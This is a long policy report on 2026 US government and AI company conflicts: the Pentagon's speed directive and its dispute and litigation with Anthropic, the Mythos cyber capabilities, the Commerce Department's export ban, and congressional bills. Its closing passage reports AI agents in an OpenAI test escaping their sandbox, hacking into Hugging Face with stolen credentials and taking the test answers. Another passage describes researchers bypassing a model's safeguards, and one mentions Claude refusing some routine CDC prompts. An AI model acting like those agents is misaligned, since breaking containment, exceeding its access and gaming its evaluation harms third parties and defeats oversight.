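Soldiers suffer both when their AI arrives late and when it fails, so the armed forces are a good place to test the premise that dropping a rule improves security on balance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly asserted that premise in January 2026. Two months later, the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic over whether a company could limit the military's use of its models.

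### The January directive

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued Hegseth's AI strategy on 9 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three coordinated memos issued that day. Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote, without estimating either risk, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

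His orders shortened or removed steps in buying, testing and approving AI:

| Stage | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| Buying models | Users should get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for choosing suppliers |
| Security approval | Offices should quickly accept one another's "authorizations to operate", the approvals that software needs before it runs on a military network |
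| Testing and certification | Officials should eliminate whatever holds up rapid experiments and fielding |
| Internal rules | A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute |
| Data | An office that refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days |
| Contracts | Within 180 days, AI contracts must include "any lawful use" language |

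Hegseth left testing in place but treated it as a possible source of delay. He told the Pentagon's AI office to track how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and to base future funding mainly on use and effect. Measuring the effect on missions might reveal failures, but he did not ask anyone to count them. In May 2025 he had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half.

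The directive covers very different uses of AI. One project offers commercial models to three million soldiers and civilian staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. Hegseth set the same 30-day deadline for both, which is easy to defend for software that drafts supply reports but much harder to defend for software that helps choose targets.

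The Barrier Removal Board's power matters most for weapons. A Pentagon policy dating from 2012 requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Because this requirement is a policy and not a law, the board could in principle waive it.

### The military case for speed

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the military has historically underused AI, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. There is good evidence that AI can make a headquarters faster. Georgetown University's CSET reported in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for finding targets, could match the output of a cell of some 2,000 people in the Iraq war. That comparison measures how many targets the soldiers processed, not how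 many they got right.

The war in Ukraine provides the strongest argument for speed. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so engineers on both sides have written software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight. A new countermeasure can make a design obsolete within months. GPS-guided Excalibur shells from the United States had passed their tests years earlier and were accurate when Ukraine first fired them. After Russia adapted its jamming, fewer than one in ten hit their targets, according to Ukrainian assessments that the press reported in 2024. An army that takes a year to approve new software would lose this kind of contest, however carefully it tested the software.

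China's armed forces have planned for "intelligentized" warfare since at least 2019, and they paraded uncrewed aircraft and submarines through Beijing in September 2025. The parade didn't prove that these weapons work, but American planners have to allow for the possibility that they do.

Hegseth's directive describes an American lead over unnamed adversaries, built partly on combat data "that no other military can replicate". It does not name China. A country with such a lead should have time for precautions, but Hegseth could answer that American soldiers often use old models, and that a lead in the laboratory doesn't help them in battle. This is a reasonable point about adoption, but it supports removing duplicate paperwork more clearly than removing tests.

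### The case for testing

The Patriot air defence system shows what can go wrong with automated weapons, though its software is far simpler than a modern AI model. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Congress's auditors found that a tiny error in how the system's computer counted time grew the longer it ran, and the battery's computer had been running for over 100 hours. A long test under realistic conditions would have exposed the fault and could have prevented the deaths. A faster update could also have prevented them, since Israel had warned of the problem two weeks earlier and corrected software reached the battery the day after the attack.

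In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified the aircraft as missiles. After the first shootdown, American commanders restricted how the crews could fire. Commanders who can't trust an automated weapon will limit its use and lose much of the speed they expected from it.

Tests of Maven found a similar weakness. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Newer software is probably much better, but the gap between good and bad weather shows why testers need to try a system in the conditions where soldiers will use it. A team of 20 that processes as many targets as 2,000 people once did has far less time to catch each mistake.

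An enemy will look for such weaknesses and exploit them. Michael himself wrote in March 2026 that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation".

Frequent updates make testing harder. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the military tests Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Before a new version goes into use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it run security tests, give it prompts that mimic real tasks, and compare its behaviour with set baselines and with people's answers. Engineers can't patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, and a good result for the old model doesn't guarantee one for the new model. Under Hegseth's directive, testers have 30 days to check each replacement.

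Whether a longer test is justified depends on the use. Suppose an AI tool handles 1,000 tasks a month, and the old model gets 100 of them wrong while the new one gets 60 wrong. Keeping the old model in use during two months of testing leads to 80 additional errors. Suppose also that the new model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw, and that the tests would catch half of such flaws. On average, testing prevents more errors than it causes only if an undetected flaw would produce more than 1,600 errors (80 ÷ 0.05).

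That is implausible for drafting documents, since the tool would have to fail at every task for over a month and a half before anyone noticed. But an enemy who finds a flaw in an air defence system could use it against every battery on the same day, which could be far worse than thousands of scattered mistakes. These numbers are invented, and in wartime both waiting and failure do more harm.

Hegseth's judgement is therefore sound for office software, and for countermeasures that the enemy will defeat within months anyway. But he did not provide the evidence needed to apply it as a general rule that includes weapons.

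### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

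In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for all its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained them to Michael in a series of emails. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he thought AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

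Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might let an enemy sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential to national security.

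Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

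Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. The government had a serious worry about this, because a commander under attack would not want to call a supplier first. Anthropic's safeguards had also interfered with official work before, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, defended the Pentagon. He argued that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on.

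Once the military had installed Claude, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The company's limits existed only in the contract, so a commander who broke them risked a legal dispute but not losing access to Claude during a battle.

The Pentagon could also have kept Claude for the uses Anthropic allowed and bought another model for the rest. If Amodei was right about Claude's reliability, dropping the ban on autonomous warfare would not have given the military a useful weapon in 2026, while the designation would deprive it of a model whose "exquisite capabilities" Hegseth had praised. The Pentagon gained freedom to use future models and warned other suppliers not to ask for similar terms.

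### The California ruling

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenges to the designation under a 2010 law on military computer systems and to Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. She suspended the designation and the orders in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

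Her reasons were these:

- **Free speech.** The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's memo justifying the designation said that the risk increased when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- **Due process.** Anthropic had no notice or chance to respond before the government acted, and officials had shown no emergency that would excuse this.
- **The law's definition.** Congress defined a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, and Anthropic had argued openly about a contract.
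- **Procedure and evidence.** The secretary has to consider milder measures first and explain to Congress why they would not work. Lin found no sign that Hegseth had done so. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

The Pentagon's explanation also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk that the company could tamper with a future version. By the summer, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect, and argued only that it did not trust the company.

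Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic at any time. Her ruling addressed punishments that went much further, such as the ban on Anthropic's business with military contractors, which the government admitted had no legal basis.

The fear that a supplier might tamper with a new version is a reason for more testing, because the military's best protection is to examine each version before using it. Hegseth's directive gives testers little time to do that.

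### The appeals ruling

The other designation rested on a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, and challenges to the designation go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, calls the law "rarely used" and contrasts it with the ordinary procurement channels the Pentagon could have used to wind down its relationship with Anthropic.

On 8 April the judges refused to suspend this designation while they reviewed it. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called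 it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Katsas held that the Pentagon had enough grounds to conclude that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk under the 2018 law. He also found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job.

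The two courts applied different laws to nearly the same events. They disagreed mainly about how closely a judge should examine an official's national security claim. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its models and found none. Katsas left the judgement about risk to Hegseth. Judges have good reason for such restraint because they can't easily tell which suppliers a military can rely on. But an official who never has to show evidence can also invoke national security to settle a contract dispute.

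The comments about unpredictability are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's directive. All large AI models, including those of Anthropic's competitors, are black boxes to some degree. If that is dangerous enough to justify excluding a supplier, it also justifies carefully testing every supplier's model before soldiers depend on it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

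The case was still open in mid-November. For now, the designation under the 2018 law restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work, and Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. The government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was a separate action.

### Companies, the executive and Congress

The lawsuits are about whether the government may punish a company for insisting on limits on military AI, not about who should set those limits.

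A company knows how its own model fails and can refuse to sell it for a use it thinks unsafe. Thayer and Lin, who disagree about most of the case, both accept that a company may decline the government's business. But Amodei is unelected, and a company's refusal restricts only its own product. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater".

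The president and the defence secretary answer to voters for how the country fights, and they see classified evidence that a company can't. But under the January directive, the officials who decide whether a risk is acceptable are also under orders to move faster. Michael, for example, supervises the monthly progress reports and set up the board that can waive internal rules.

A contract that permits "any lawful use" of AI allows every use the law does not forbid, so the remaining limits are largely up to Congress. Anyone who shares Amodei's worry about surveillance therefore needs Congress to update the law, because a change of supplier or defence secretary could remove a limit that exists only in a contract or a policy. Congress could also require tests for particular kinds of military AI, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

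On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's use of drones and robots, partly because the military's system for buying weapons was too slow (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. It needs authority from Congress, but Hegseth may not wait for that. The command's planners wrote in November that he can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass a law (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

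International rules on autonomous weapons are further away. At United Nations talks in Geneva on 21 November, governments agreed only to hold more talks, aiming to develop new rules within two years. The American command should be running about a year before then. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the governments left the question open, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Meanwhile, each country's new drone units give its rivals a reason to build their own, which is the security dilemma again. American companies and laws can limit only American weapons, so limits on Russian or Chinese ones would require an international agreement.

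## Government control over the release of AI models, 2026

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on an AI model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models on national security grounds, and the company had to switch them off worldwide. President Biden's reporting order, which President Trump had repealed, gave officials no such power.

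The change began with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which proved very good at breaking into computer systems.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

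Hackers have to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to steal data or seize control. The best evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability concerns exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a likely range of three to 13 months. It puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

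Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a whole cyberattack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had succeeded at all. It also completed 73 per cent of expert-level exercises in single skills, which no model could complete before April 2025. A later version took over the network in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. But nobody was defending these networks, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and it started with access to them, so the results are clearer evidence of a danger to small, poorly protected organisations than to a well-guarded bank.

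The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that experts have checked many times, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the belief that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models "just not true" and complains that Anthropic won't release details.

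Flaws were being found much faster than they were fixed. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, so more fixes were on the way, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

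Even a short lead is useful here because it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with such a model before attackers can use one to exploit them. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind on cyber skills, as AISI estimates, a model as good as the one Anthropic announced in April 2026 would be available for anyone to download some time between August and November.

### Why the White House changed course

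Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's model Mythos, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). White House officials opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to 120 companies instead of about 50, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Fortune (2026) called the turn towards oversight a "head-spinning policy pirouette".

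Earlier warnings about AI had mostly concerned future pathogens or machines out of control, which sceptical officials could dismiss as forecasts. A bank, however, could confirm a flaw in its own software within hours. The danger also fitted the administration's view of security, since a foreign government could use a model that found such flaws to attack American banks and power grids.

Officials also wanted to use the model themselves. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, two months after the Pentagon issued it. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. That would help American agencies defend themselves and, if they chose, attack others, but it would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous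 model.

### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May in front of technology executives. He cancelled the ceremony, telling reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a revised order on 2 June. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* compares the signed order with a leaked draft and finds one notable change, a cut in the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

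The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up this process:

1. Officials develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret American networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
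3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.
4. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

Developers can refuse to take part, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. Trump shortened the review because he was worried about the lead, but the change saves time only for companies that take part, since a company that declined would lose no time under either version.

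CSIS doubted that the order would change what companies did, because the main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. The order does bring in the NSA, which knows more about hacking than CAISI. It is narrower than Biden's order because it would not cover a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

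Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liked the voluntary approach but thought the NSA's director had too much discretion over which models to examine and which partners to approve. He said a government could "weaponize" that discretion against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests.

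Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the letter a misunderstanding and said it gave no details. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

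The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the researchers had obtained only minor findings. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could find the same software flaws. If so, the directive denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but government testers could check its claim about other models.

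The directive's main advantage was speed. Congress would have needed months at best to pass a law against a dangerous model, while Lutnick's letter took effect within hours. Export control law already let the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and without notice, that it needed a licence. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, argued that export controls work only where there are "physical chokepoints", such as a shipment of numbered parts. This is a good objection to controlling software that people can copy, but it applies less to Fable 5, which ran on servers that Anthropic used or rented. The company could cut off every user in an evening.

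It is less clear whether the law covered this use. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could respond that a foreign company can collect enough answers to copy a model by distillation. However, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China but applied it to people from everywhere. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible on its face, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use of American technology. Its members evidently thought existing law did not fully cover such use.

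The department also had no published standard, and other developers could not tell from the letter how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said officials had made their own assessment of the risks.

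The ban applied equally to allies and rivals. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found it "cartoonish" that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using American models. Others thought Anthropic had brought the ban on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", you should expect a government to believe you.

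Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, possibly including engineers who could have repaired the safeguards. The rule exempts citizens and permanent residents, including many people born abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, but they overstate the effect of such a ban when they conclude that it locks most engineers out of their own models. Even a much smaller share would include people whom a laboratory can't easily replace.

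The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own machines. A Japanese developer, Sakana, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Neither company could have trained a model in response to the letter, but both could use the letter in their advertising. The White House is counting on other countries to build on American technology, but the shutdown gave foreign customers, such as a hospital in Germany or a bank in India, a reason to avoid it.

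The directive lasted 18 days and applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence service. It is easiest to defend as an emergency stop while experts checked Amazon's report, but that check might have taken only a few days.

### The reversal and GPT-5.6

On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it said stopped the reported bypass in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

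Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models, quick warnings about new ways to bypass its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as an uneasy truce. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and few investors want shares in a company whose main product the government might shut down.

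At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in late June only to a small group of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that this should not become normal. It wrote that such limits keep "the best tools" from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

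Developers could no longer easily refuse a government request. When a congressman asked how officials could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The June order had ruled out a mandatory licence, but the threat of such limits meant that the voluntary review could work much like one, without the published criteria and deadlines that a licensing law would normally contain.

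### Amodei's alternative

Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Dario Amodei called for a law that would let the government block AI models. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws such as California's, arguing that nobody knew enough about the dangers to write good safety standards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that this changed with Mythos Preview. He wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers.

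Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified outsider would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three risks worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model or order its withdrawal only if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

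These limits would have changed the events of June by requiring officials to have an outside assessment of Fable 5 and a defensible reason connected with cyberattacks. Rules against favouritism would also have mattered to a company that was suing the Pentagon at the time.

The comparison with aircraft has weaknesses. Aviation regulators have a century of crashes to learn from, while nobody has an agreed test for whether an AI system will escape control. The FAA can also take more than five years to certify a new airliner, by which time an AI model would be long out of date. Amodei recognises part of the problem, writing that in Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, requirements that hardly matter could take 95 per cent of the effort while bigger dangers go unnoticed. A company can rewrite such a policy in a week, much faster than Congress can amend a statute.

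### Objections to a power to block

Sacks had long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. A testing law would favour developers that already employ many safety researchers, as Anthropic does. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways to bypass a model's safeguards. It would score how much ability a bypass unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Lutnick could have used such a scale to judge Amazon's report. But if a regulator adopted it, competitors would have to pass a test written by four of the industry's largest companies.

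Anthropic was the first company to have a model blocked under the kind of power it was asking for, and it kept asking for a law, which weakens the charge of regulatory capture. The aviation example suggests that capture is most likely when a company's own employees do the regulator's testing. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. The risk of capture under Amodei's proposal would therefore depend heavily on who pays the private testers and who can dismiss them.

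Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Fable 5's classifiers run on servers that Anthropic controls, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without classifiers. A regulator who approved Fable 5 because of its classifiers would have to reject an open model with the same abilities. That would be reasonable, but an American rule would not bind Chinese developers. American developers might have to give up open models at the frontier while their customers downloaded Chinese models.

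OpenAI's point about defenders applies to any review before release. Under the June order, the government's 30 days come before trusted partners get a model, so the people who repair software would also have to wait. A 30-day wait before Glasswing began would have given attackers another month to find the same flaws first. The loss would be smaller for open-source projects, whose maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. Regulators could avoid most of the harm by letting defenders use a model during testing. The June directive instead cut Glasswing partners off from Mythos 5 for two weeks, although they still had the slightly weaker Mythos Preview.

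### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major laws on frontier models, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

Under each of them, a new regulator inside the Commerce Department would decide whether to block a model. Lutnick's letter came from the same department, so it is very important whether the commerce secretary could overrule the regulator. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine a model before its developer decided to release it.

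The bills differ more on the test a model has to pass. The FRONTIER Act provides for evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards. This avoids writing today's guesses into law, but a developer might not know in advance what would get its model blocked, as Anthropic complained in June. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, so officials could act on a large jump in capability from one model to the next as well as on a particular danger. It would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions.

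If a model needs government approval before release, a slow decision could use up a short lead. A law that requires approval therefore needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. That rule could protect the lead by releasing the model automatically, or protect the public by holding it back. The SAFE AI Act has a different timing problem, because most of its measures would start only 18 months after signing. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, when Chinese developers could have models well beyond today's American ones.

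A developer that loses also needs somewhere to appeal. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down a decision that lacks adequate reasons. Congress exempted most export control decisions from such review, which left Anthropic little choice in June but to negotiate. Companies could use the Act to challenge the new regulator unless Congress exempted it too, but such cases can be slow. In Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, Judge Lin suspended the designation within weeks but took until late August to reach a final ruling. A panel with security clearances and a two-week deadline would suit both sides better, because it could see secret evidence and would rule while the model was still worth selling.

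### The Super Intelligence Force and the cryptography findings

While Congress considered a civilian regulator, Trump gave intelligence officials more of the work. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), on 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton oversees the agencies best placed to judge what China or Russia could do with a powerful model. But his office has no general authority to approve or forbid commercial products, and much of what it learns stays secret. In November, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", so the task force was probably not a first step towards Amodei's FAA-style regulator.

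On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A review of released models would not have caught this discovery. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected. Both companies plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027.

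On 2 December, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change. British officials, whom the Americans had briefed, confirmed the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

Withholding the methods makes sense because a weak cryptographic algorithm takes much longer to replace than a single faulty program. Everyone who uses it has to switch, including banks, phone makers and governments. If Chinese developers catch up after their usual seven months, they could find the weaknesses in about July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI should have switched by then, but many hospitals and small companies will not have. Faster AI development would do little to help them, and they would benefit more from money and deadlines for switching.

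Keeping the weaknesses secret also requires trusting those who know about them. The NSA could use the weaknesses to read the messages of countries that have not yet changed their systems. Officials in those countries know only that they should move to the newer standards.

The two companies chose to report the findings. The June order would not have required them to, since it is voluntary and covers the period before a release. Evaluators working inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could have learned of them without waiting for an executive to call.

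## The AI companies' call to slow down and its rejection, 2026

For years, technology companies had cited the race with China to argue against regulation. In the summer of 2026, leaders of the largest American AI companies asked the government to help them slow down, and officials refused, citing the same race.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement. By then Claude was writing about 80 per cent of the company's code, and a typical Anthropic engineer was producing eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, according to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026). Anthropic wrote that slowing down, if it were possible, would "likely be a good thing". It was the first frontier developer to explicitly ask for a globally coordinated way to pause, according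 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Seven weeks later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had hacked other companies. It had been testing two models on a set of hacking problems. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable model that it had not released. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes what the agents did:

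1. They broke out of the sandbox, the sealed environment in which OpenAI was running the test.
2. They found a software flaw that nobody had known about and used it to reach the internet.
3. With stolen login details and further exploits, they entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
4. They took the answers to the test.

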